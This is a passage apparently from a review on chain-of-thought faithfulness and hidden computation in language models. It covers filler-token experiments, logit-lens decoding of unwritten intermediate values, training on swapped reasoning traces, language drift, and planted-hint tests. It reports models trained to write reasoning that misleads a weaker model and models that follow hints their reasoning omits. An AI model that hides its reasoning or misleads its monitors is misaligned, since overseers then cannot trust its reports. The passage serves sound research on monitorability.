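The method was hard to learn without the written sums. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% in all three runs. Pfau and colleagues also tried written solutions closer to the way people work, in which each step depends on the result of an earlier one. In eight of nine runs, models trained on these solutions gained nothing from dots. Models cannot use dots to carry out such steps, because dots add no serial depth. People mostly explain things step by step, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models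 of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler. They expected that to change if ordinary text turned out to contain enough work that can be split into parallel parts.

### Gains in recent models

By 2025, some large models were benefiting from filler without special training. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on questions that require chaining three facts. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy rose from 18% to 34% when 300 counting tokens came before the answer.

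*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, with 13 models. The tasks included arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and multiplication of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt began with ten solved examples and told the model to give only the number. In the filler condition, the numbers 1 to 100 appeared between each question and its answer.

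| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

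The gains vary a lot, and some models show none. The largest apparent gain in the study, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, is probably not real. About 90% of that model's filler responses included explicit reasoning despite the instructions. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses, and the rest were probably answers to easier problems. Results for Opus 4.5 show how much this can inflate a score. When that model wrote its own count, it reasoned explicitly in 61% of its outputs and scored 67% on the others. When the experimenters supplied the opening of the answer, leaving it no chance to reason in words, it scored 57% or 58%.

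It isn't clear how these models acquired the ability. Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach it to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, by training it to imitate Opus 4.5's filler and answers. The training improved its accuracy equally with and without filler. Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. On 10,000 multiplication problems, the trained model scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

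### Whether filler only changes how the prompt is read

A model may answer better with filler without using the filler to work on the question. The extra tokens also shift the positions of later tokens and redirect attention, and they might simply put the network into a state in which it answers better.

*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) gives the strongest evidence for this explanation. Long runs of punctuation in a prompt improved several models' reasoning scores, mainly by shifting activations in the first layer. Making a similar shift directly, without adding any tokens, also improved scores, so the extra positions can't have been essential in those cases.

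*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that filler such as spaces, tabs and dashes raised scores on general-knowledge and science questions by up to 12.4 points. The paper treats these tokens as extra room for computation. Smaller models gained the most, which also raises doubts about that explanation, since larger models would be expected to gain more if computing over filler were an advanced skill.

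Filler can also act as an instruction. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers with 90.6% accuracy after ten examples, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when a list of animal names came before the answer. Baherwani and colleagues found that the animal names caused the model to write at length instead of using the short answer format. Fibonacci numbers in the same place raised its score by 1.5 points.

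Several controls count against the objection, at least for Opus 4.5. Repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication question raised accuracy by 8.9 points. Repeating it before the question raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, and on nested arithmetic accuracy fell slightly. A transformer processes tokens from left to right, so it can't use tokens that come before the question to work on the answer. Removing the sentence that told the model about the filler made no difference, so the model wasn't just following a hint to think harder.

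Another experiment by Baherwani and colleagues weakens the evidence from the placement test. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples and blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, including the question. The model scored 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with the blocked filler. The blocked filler thus produced nearly all of the small gain, even though its positions contained no information about the question. Filler after a question can therefore help for reasons unrelated to working on the question, and the placement test cannot rule out those reasons for Opus 4.5. Ruling them out requires examining the activations, which outsiders can do only with open models.

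### What DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 compute over dots

Brauer and colleagues did this for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Neither had gone through reinforcement learning for written reasoning. All the tasks have intermediate values that an experimenter can name and look for.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
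| Two facts | Tungsten's atomic number plus carbon's | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

The arrows run from no filler to the best filler condition. For the single-fact task, Brauer and colleagues kept only facts that the model could usually recall when asked directly, so failures on that task had to come mostly from difficulty using a fact rather than not knowing it.

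The system-of-equations task gives the model values for variables with nonsense names, some of which aren't needed for the answer. One prompt sets "bec" to 50 and defines "cad" as twice "bec" minus 21, then asks for twice "cad" minus 29. The model has to compute 100, then 79, then 158 and finally 129. Kimi K2 got a slightly easier version because it did so badly on the original.

Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains on the single-fact task, while scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse. Filler placed before the question had no effect. With counting filler, 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers on the two-fact task changed from wrong to right, but its net gain was small, so a fair number must also have changed from right to wrong. Another large open model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on letters but nothing on addition.

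The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, a successor that Moonshot AI trained to reason in writing. Brauer and colleagues suppressed the written reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section. In another test, they let the model produce the filler itself, which it did correctly in 927 of 1,300 attempts. On those attempts, it solved 39.2% of the systems of equations after 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25, compared with 28.7% with no filler.

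### Tracing the values through the network

Brauer and colleagues first measured attention to see how the dots might help. Without filler, the position where DeepSeek V3 forms its answer directs up to 15.8% of its attention to the question and most of the rest to the instructions and solved examples. With filler, the same layer directs 3% or 4% of that position's attention to the question and 13% to 18% to the filler. The filler positions attend to the question and to each other, so information travels from the question through the filler to the answer.

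They then used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the tokens they would predict if the network stopped there. For a question about tungsten and carbon, it might show "74" over one dot and "6" over another. Across many two-fact problems, the first atomic number appeared most strongly near the start of the filler and the second later. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got a problem wrong, both atomic numbers usually still appeared but their sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

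A value can be present in the activations without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues tested for an effect by swapping activations between problems. For example, one prompt asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and another asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. They ran both prompts, then replaced the keys and values stored at the first prompt's dots with those from the second. If the first prompt's answer depends on what is stored at the dots, the swap should make 107 more likely.

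Over 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the swap moved the other problem's answer from about 96th place to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. It ranked first, and so became the model's answer, in 13% of cases. For the systems of equations, it moved from 236th to 15th, but the model gave it only 6.4% of the time. The swap changed the model's answer to about 35% of the systems of equations, usually to one that was wrong for both problems.

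These full-swap rates are modest, but they suggest that the dots are one of several influences on the answer. The swap left the original question in place, so the model could still read it directly. A more targeted version of the test makes it hard to attribute the effect to general disruption. On two-fact problems with 50 dots, Brauer and colleagues swapped only the 12 positions where the logit lens had found the first atomic number. This produced 93% of the shift in rank they got from swapping all the filler. Swapping the other 41 positions had little effect and never changed the answer to the other problem's.

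### Decoding the hidden values

The experimenters in these tests knew which numbers to look for, but an auditor wouldn't, so Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that needs no answer key. It applies the logit lens to the second half of the layers at every filler position, then subtracts the average result across problems to remove tokens that always appear. It adds up each token's scores and keeps the top 50 tokens. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads this list and guesses what the first model was working out, without seeing the question.

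With Sonnet as the judge, the top two guesses included the right value or values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. These figures cover only problems that the first model had answered correctly, and they partly reflect the judge's general knowledge. For two-fact problems on DeepSeek V3, both atomic numbers were the top two numbers on the list in 35% of cases. Sonnet raised this to 82% by combining the numbers with fragments of element names that were also on the list. Its success rate fell to 36% when Brauer and colleagues removed everything except numbers, and to 39% when they kept the names but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones.

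The systems of equations offer no such context, since the variable names are nonsense. The middle value, such as the 79 in the example, was among the top two numbers in 82% of cases, and the judge added almost nothing. This is probably the clearest evidence that the model does unwritten work at the dots, because the prompt never states the middle value and the model can't have memorised it.

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values are numbers or names, which the logit lens can express as tokens. The lens would miss a computation that exists only in patterns of attention, and an intention to mislead someone may not correspond to any single word. The experiments also gave the models no reason to conceal their work.

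### One pass spread over many positions

A language model can reach the same answer with filler dots as with written steps, but in a rather different way. Brauer and colleagues compared no filler, 25 dots and written reasoning on 500 systems of equations.

With no filler, the values in the chain from 50 to 129 appear at the position where the answer forms, with earlier values in lower layers and later values in higher ones. With dots as filler, the values follow the same layer order but are spread across many positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it.

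Adding dots therefore seems more like giving a single forward pass extra working space than like letting the model reason step by step without words. The network can store intermediate results at the dots' separate positions, but each new step still has to happen in a higher layer.

The failures on two-fact problems show the practical difference. The model often had 74 and 6 available and still didn't produce 80. In a written chain of thought, it would first write down both numbers, which would leave an easy addition for a new forward pass. Brauer and colleagues are cautious about the comparison, which rests on a visual summary of one task in one model. But it fits the theory and would explain why written reasoning still helps far more than filler in the tests by Baherwani and colleagues.

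### Long calculations without writing

Another kind of test measures how long a calculation a model can do without writing out any steps. In an informal benchmark called LatentMathBench, the model is given a list of simple operations on a few variables, such as subtracting one from another, and must reply with only a number, the final value. Each response was checked to confirm that it used no reasoning tokens. The result is a 50% horizon, the number of steps at which the model gets the answer right half the time.

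GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about four times that of the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times that of GPT-4. Pachocki had said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so the author concluded that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor predictor of how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

The author later found that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long but simple list without doing every step. Division, for instance, can shrink many starting values to the same small number. Two new versions of the benchmark made such guesses harder. One used only swaps between variables, and the other used addition, subtraction and bitwise exclusive-or. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

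Even the new versions don't measure serial depth directly. A model can repeatedly combine swaps in pairs, so a list of 64 needs only six rounds. The original version's prompt also followed each operation with a short note to think of the variable's new value, which gave the model extra positions to work in. Astra may have more layers of computation, or it may have learned to use a similar number better. The benchmark doesn't show which is true, but either way Astra can do much more than its predecessors before it writes its first reasoning token.

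### Empty tokens and unwritten work

A strong model can solve some problems that seem to need a chain of thought without writing anything before the answer. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% on four-digit multiplication and 99.8% on nested arithmetic with neither reasoning nor filler. The experimenters had less control over GPT-5.5 than over Opus 4.5, because OpenAI's interface doesn't let them supply the start of the answer. Still, if GPT-5.5 wrote out the steps of such a multiplication, its answer might not depend on any of them, even if every step were correct.

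We can learn even less from the number of tokens when they are filler. Every problem in a given condition gets the same number of dots, whether the model has to recall one fact or follow a chain of equations. Adding dots raises accuracy up to a point, after which it levels off and then falls. The count measures how much extra computation is available to the model, but finding out how the model uses it requires examining the activations.

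Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model follow an extra rule while it works on its main task. They told Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of a product whenever the product was odd. Having it count as filler raised its success on the odd cases from 33.5% to 44.5%, without reducing its accuracy on the multiplications it answered. The model could check this rule from the factors' last digits without multiplying, because a product is odd only when both factors are. On harder rules about remainders, the gains from filler were not significant. The filler was always a count from 1 to 100, so a reader could not tell from it whether the model had checked the rule.

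Ordinary sentences can be just as uninformative. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B solve two problems in one response and penalised it for discussing the second problem while working on the first. It learned to write uninformative text in the first section. Deleting that text lowered accuracy on the second problem from 96.5% to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored the score, so the model needed some text there but no particular content.

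They also rewarded the model for answering correctly while writing reasoning that would mislead a weaker model. It learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", argue for a wrong answer, and then give the right one at the end. Anyone who took the "wait" as a sign of second thoughts would have been wrong, although the training had rewarded misleading text.

These findings do not establish that models deliberate over dots. Brauer and colleagues recovered facts and sums leading to a single correct result, but the experiments did not show a model weighing one possible answer against another. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler might let a model consider several candidate answers at once. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-235B was more likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts, but hardly more likely to solve it on any one attempt. Baherwani and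 colleagues acknowledge that more varied answers would be enough to explain this, and they have no direct evidence that the activations hold several candidates at once. They suggest testing for this by generating many answers from the same stored filler activations.

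## Training on reasoning text that does not fit the problem

Experiments with filler such as dots can't show whether a model that writes real steps needs them to be about the problem, because dots have no meaning. Some researchers have tested this by training models on reasoning text copied from other problems. On mazes, these models did about as well as models trained on matching text, and sometimes much better. But on long chains of arithmetic, they did no better than models that wrote no reasoning.

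These experiments use puzzles for which a program can check every step. A trace, the written record of the steps, is valid if it correctly derives the answer under the rules of the puzzle. It is faithful if it reports how the answer was actually reached. A student who copies a proof from a book hands in a valid derivation that isn't faithful. An honest record of muddled work would be faithful even though the derivation is invalid.

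### Mazes with a solver's notes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the A* search algorithm solving it, and the path. The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started from random weights, so they had not already learned meanings for the tokens from ordinary language.

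A* keeps an open list of cells it could explore next and a closed list of cells it has finished with. It gives each cell $n$ on the open list a score:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start, and $h(n)$ is what the distance to the goal would be if there were no walls. The algorithm repeatedly closes the cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. Once it closes the goal, it can read off the path. Each line of the trace records one cell being created or closed, with its coordinates and both distances.

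The checker replays the trace, which may be thousands of tokens long, line by line. It rejects the whole trace if any line explores a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, or closes a cell that was never on the open list. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

One model trained on 500,000 correct traces of mazes without loops solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. In a smaller experiment with training traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 87.9% on mazes of similar length to 51.8% on mazes for which A* needs 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Longer traces have more places for an error, and the most common fault was a malformed line, so many of the invalid traces may still have been largely about the right maze. A more telling fault appeared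 in about 8% of the first model's responses, where every step followed the rules but the path was not the one the steps had found.

### Swapping the traces

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training mazes, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the A* trace of an unrelated maze. They also trained a model on paths alone. The table shows the percentage of test mazes solved, grouped by the method used to generate them. The first three methods produce mazes without loops, the drunkard's walk produces open caves, and the last places walls at random.

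| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

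The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they matched or beat the models trained on correct traces on almost every test. The pattern for random walls held when Valmeekam and colleagues changed the starting weights or the shuffle.

The experiment doesn't show why the swapped traces helped. A model that imitates them writes text unrelated to its own maze, so the text can't carry partial results. The extra positions may have let the network do more computation, as dots can. Learning to predict A* traces may also have taught it something about moving through grids. Swapped traces could beat correct ones because a model that relies on its trace will carry any mistake in it over to the path, while a model trained on swapped traces has learned to ignore what it wrote.

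Mixing the two kinds of trace worked less well than using only one. In a smaller set of 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces grew, then recovered when every trace was swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

They also trained the models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final path. This did not repair invalid reasoning, and it made the reasoning worse in one of the two models trained on correct traces. That model, trained on random-wall mazes, went from solving 56.2% of such mazes to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the Wilson model trained on correct traces, accuracy rose by about ten points and validity stayed at 97% or 98%. The Wilson model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy but still produced no valid traces.

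### Arithmetic that needs its steps

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar test on iGSM, a generator of artificial school maths problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has three more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find how many organs the marsh has. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The marsh therefore has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 glands. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14. The generator records which quantities each step should use, so a program can also check whether a step uses the right ones.

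Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations. They swapped traces between problems, left them out, or scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences into one unreadable block. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
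| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Models with swapped traces did slightly worse than models with no traces. The 81.7% figure comes from short problems, most of which a model can solve without writing anything. On long problems, the models with swapped traces did little better than always answering zero. The theory of serial depth predicts this result for long chains of dependent steps. Finding a path through a maze may allow more parallel work.

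Even the model trained only on correct traces often wrote invalid ones when the problems got harder. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations contained no malformed line or wrong sum, so the checker could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem. Usually a step had used the wrong quantity. In the manatee problem, for example, a model could add the number of manatees instead of glands and still get the right total, because both are 21.

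### What carries over to pretrained models

The maze results may not apply to pretrained language models, because the maze models never learned a language, whereas a pretrained model's tokens start out with ordinary meanings.

Valmeekam and colleagues ran their experiment on one such model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with the A* steps written as English sentences. On Wilson mazes, it solved 99.7% after training on paths alone, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On depth-first mazes, the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. They consider this largely consistent with their main result, because the model trained on swapped traces far outperformed the untrained one, which solved about 1% of either kind. But it did no better than the model trained on paths alone, whereas correct traces raised the score on depth-first mazes by 21 points.

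Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned two small pretrained models to answer questions about a passage, training them on correct answers paired with deliberately wrong reasoning traces. One question asks where a man worked while he was employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The fine-tuned Llama model wrote that the relevant fact was his job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly answered that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia. Training on wrong traces did not consistently lower accuracy. But a model can do the one or two lookups this kind of question needs in a single forward pass, so it is a weak test of whether a trace's meaning matters when the steps are hard.

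Training on traces that contain mistakes is different from training on traces about something else. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, then fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on either the attempts with correct final answers or those with wrong ones. Models trained only on failed attempts reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on successes. After training only on failed attempts, Qwen3-4B solved 34.6% of the training problems, up from 13.1%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned how to organise a solution. *Shape of Thought* (2025) adds that how closely the training text resembles what the model would write itself may matter as much as whether it is correct. Neither result shows that the meaning of the training text doesn't matter, because a failed attempt still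 sets up the right problem and may get most of its steps right.

If a model does well at a task after training on swapped traces, that shows meaningful text isn't always necessary, but not that a deployed model ignores the meaning of its own reasoning. The deployed model could have learned to use the link between text and problem, which the swap removes. To find out what a deployed model uses, researchers have to change that model's own text and see what happens to its answer.

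### The case against calling tokens thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, who ran many of these experiments, draw a broader conclusion from them in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026). They accept that intermediate tokens improve answers, but they object to treating the tokens as showing how the model reached those answers. They say that doing so gives people false confidence and leads researchers to pursue the wrong questions.

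The main example Kambhampati and colleagues give is DeepSeek's "aha moment". A person who says "aha" is usually reporting a change in their state of mind. When a model writes it, they argue, the next forward pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token as input. They suggest that the model may just be imitating how people write when they solve problems. They are right about the next pass, but the activations that produced the "aha" might still have registered an error.

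Puduppully and colleagues show how the look of a trace can mislead. Models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities a question needs. Earlier researchers took this as evidence of planning, but the training traces also contained only those quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity, only 40.2% of its traces on 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. They also asked the original model about a different quantity in the same problem. On larger problems, the share of its correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%, and most of those steps led towards the answer to the original question. The model still avoided unnecessary steps in about nine in ten correct answers, so it adapted to the question to some extent, but much less reliably than its usual traces suggested.

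Kambhampati and colleagues also report an experiment in which people saw a model's answer with or without its reasoning and could not check the answer. Seeing the reasoning, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept wrong answers. Bhambri and colleagues had 100 participants rate four kinds of reasoning trace. Models learned best from the long traces written by DeepSeek-R1, but participants rated those the least interpretable and gave them 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort.

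Kambhampati and colleagues propose thinking of the tokens as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task $T$, an addition $PA$ is useful if

$$P(\text{LLM}(T + PA) \text{ solves } T) > P(\text{LLM}(T) \text{ solves } T)$$

This condition does not require $PA$ to make sense to a person. They would therefore let training shape the tokens only for accuracy and have people check the answer instead of the reasoning. They make an exception for messages to outside tools, which the tool must be able to interpret.

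They claim only that intermediate tokens need not have a readable meaning. They suspect that when tokens do have one, it is a "fortuitous coincidence" of the training data. That seems too strong. If training on human text regularly leads models to use words in their ordinary sense, as Korbak and colleagues expect, then the readable meaning has a cause and people can make some use of it.

### Tokens as stored state

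Levy and colleagues treat chain-of-thought tokens as state, the stored information that a process needs in order to continue. This is a middle position between reading the tokens as an explanation and dismissing them. Unlike a log, state doesn't have to record what happened, so very different computations can leave the same state behind. For example, a program could work out two Catalan numbers at a time and write down only the second. Its notes would be correct and necessary, but they wouldn't show how it got from one written number to the next.

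The scrambled traces fit this view well. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, Puduppully and colleagues' model solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for the model that wrote no trace. The scrambled block still contained the names and numbers, and the model could apparently use them even though a person could not follow the text. However, the later sentences were intact, and accuracy collapsed when the whole trace was scrambled. Swapped traces fit the view badly because they contain nothing about the problem, so any benefit they had in the mazes did not come from storing results.

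Levy and colleagues think it may be hard for the same tokens to both store the model's state and explain its reasoning. The most useful notes for the next computation could be compressed or out of order, while a clear explanation might take up space the model needs. The two uses often don't conflict. For example, writing down a subtotal stores a result for the model and shows it to the reader. Whether the two uses diverge depends on what training rewards.

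### Reasoning language that drifts

Some reasoning text is already hard to read. Evaluators at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, came across a passage in GPT-5's internal reasoning that included "Ear illusions" and stray punctuation before it turned to the final code. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, cite this passage as an extreme case of language drift, a model's move away from ordinary human usage. They define drift as

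$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $P(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a question $x$, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two match and grows without limit as the model stops giving any real probability to things people would write.

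Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has an upper limit when a model learns by imitating a fixed set of examples, but no limit when training rewards only the final answer. This shows that rewarding only the answer allows unlimited drift, not that it causes drift. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they take this to mean that keeping reasoning readable will reduce performance. The proof supports this less than it seems to, because a model can get the highest possible reward only by putting all its probability on one answer to each question. This alone makes the divergence infinite, even if the reasoning text stays the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this but reply that on problems people get wrong, pairing human-style reasoning with right answers would change what the reasoning means. But a model could also write a clear, correct argument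 that people rarely think of, which would count as drift and still be easy to read.

Sullivan and Koller's experiment is more informative. They trained three small base models on school maths, either by imitating worked solutions or by reinforcement learning, with five runs of each. Other models then read part of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed what answer it would reach. For the Llama and Gemma models, text from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than text from imitation. For example, one Llama model used the cost of a dog to mean the cost of grooming it. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer, so Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift happens when a model learns to do something new, though three small models and one set of problems can't establish this.

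The Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were also worse than their imitation-trained counterparts at following text from other runs of the same model. The runs seem to have diverged from one another, as one would expect if the tokens only have to be usable by the model that writes them.

Larger models show a weaker version of the same pattern. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave partial chains of thought from 12 open models to two much weaker ones and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful text (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first, so a capable model can still write reasoning that others can use. Models with low scores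 probably skip steps that a weaker model would need, rather than writing gibberish.

Rewarding shorter reasoning also changes its language. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) describes models that shifted to a telegraphic style under such training, with notes such as "cosine even, sine odd" that a mathematician could still read. The models largely went back to ordinary sentences in a later phase that aimed at accuracy.

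## Causes of the answer that the written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning text can be readable, on topic and free of obvious mistakes but still leave out what decided the answer. Many researchers nevertheless rely on it as an account of what the model computed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and they estimate that 21.7% of the papers do this.

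To test whether a chain of thought leaves out causes of an answer, a researcher needs to know at least one real cause. Researchers usually add a hint to the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Models often follow hints that their reasoning never mentions, but the rate varies widely with the model, the hint and the method of judging.

### How a planted-hint test works

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the acceleration of a car that goes from rest to 20 metres per second in 8 seconds. The model divides 20 by 8 and picks 2.5. The experimenter asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is 1.6. If the model still picks 2.5, the hint had no visible effect and the experimenter sets the case aside. If the model switches to 1.6, the experimenter reads its chain of thought, which might defer to the professor or derive 1.6 without mentioning the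 professor.

After many questions, the experimenter can calculate a rate:

$$\text{Faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the text acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

This shows only whether the text reports one known factor, which is one part of faithfulness.

Some switches happen by chance, because sampling is random, and a model that lands on 1.6 by accident has no influence to report. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, correct for this by subtracting how often the model picks the same option when there is no hint:

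$$\Delta = \text{rate of following the hint without acknowledging it} - \text{rate of picking that option with no hint}$$

For example, a model might pick the hinted option on 3 of 60 questions without the hint and on 21 of 60 with it. If its written reasoning acknowledges the hint in 9 of those 21 cases, the faithfulness rate is 43%. The other 12 cases are 20% of all 60 questions, and subtracting the 5% expected by chance leaves a $\Delta$ of 15 percentage points.

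### From early models to open reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave other reasons for choosing B and never mentioned the pattern.

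Developers had not trained those models to reason at length. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models with that training, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of the hints it followed, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models still mention cues significantly more often than models without such training, even after accounting for false positives.

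Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions on academic subjects and graduate-level science. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, so a switch to the hinted answer could not be a model fixing its own mistake on the second attempt. Models switched to the answer given in a written hint in 10,276 cases. The table shows the percentage of these cases that each of two judging methods counted as acknowledging the hint.

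| Hint | Switches | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A data tag in the prompt contains the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
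| All | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The keyword method counts any case where the text contains a phrase such as "the professor said", while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The models therefore seem to have mentioned the professor almost every time, but given the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer only about half the time.

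With Sonnet as the judge, scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found for it. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A model's score on one of these tests is therefore not a stable property of the model.

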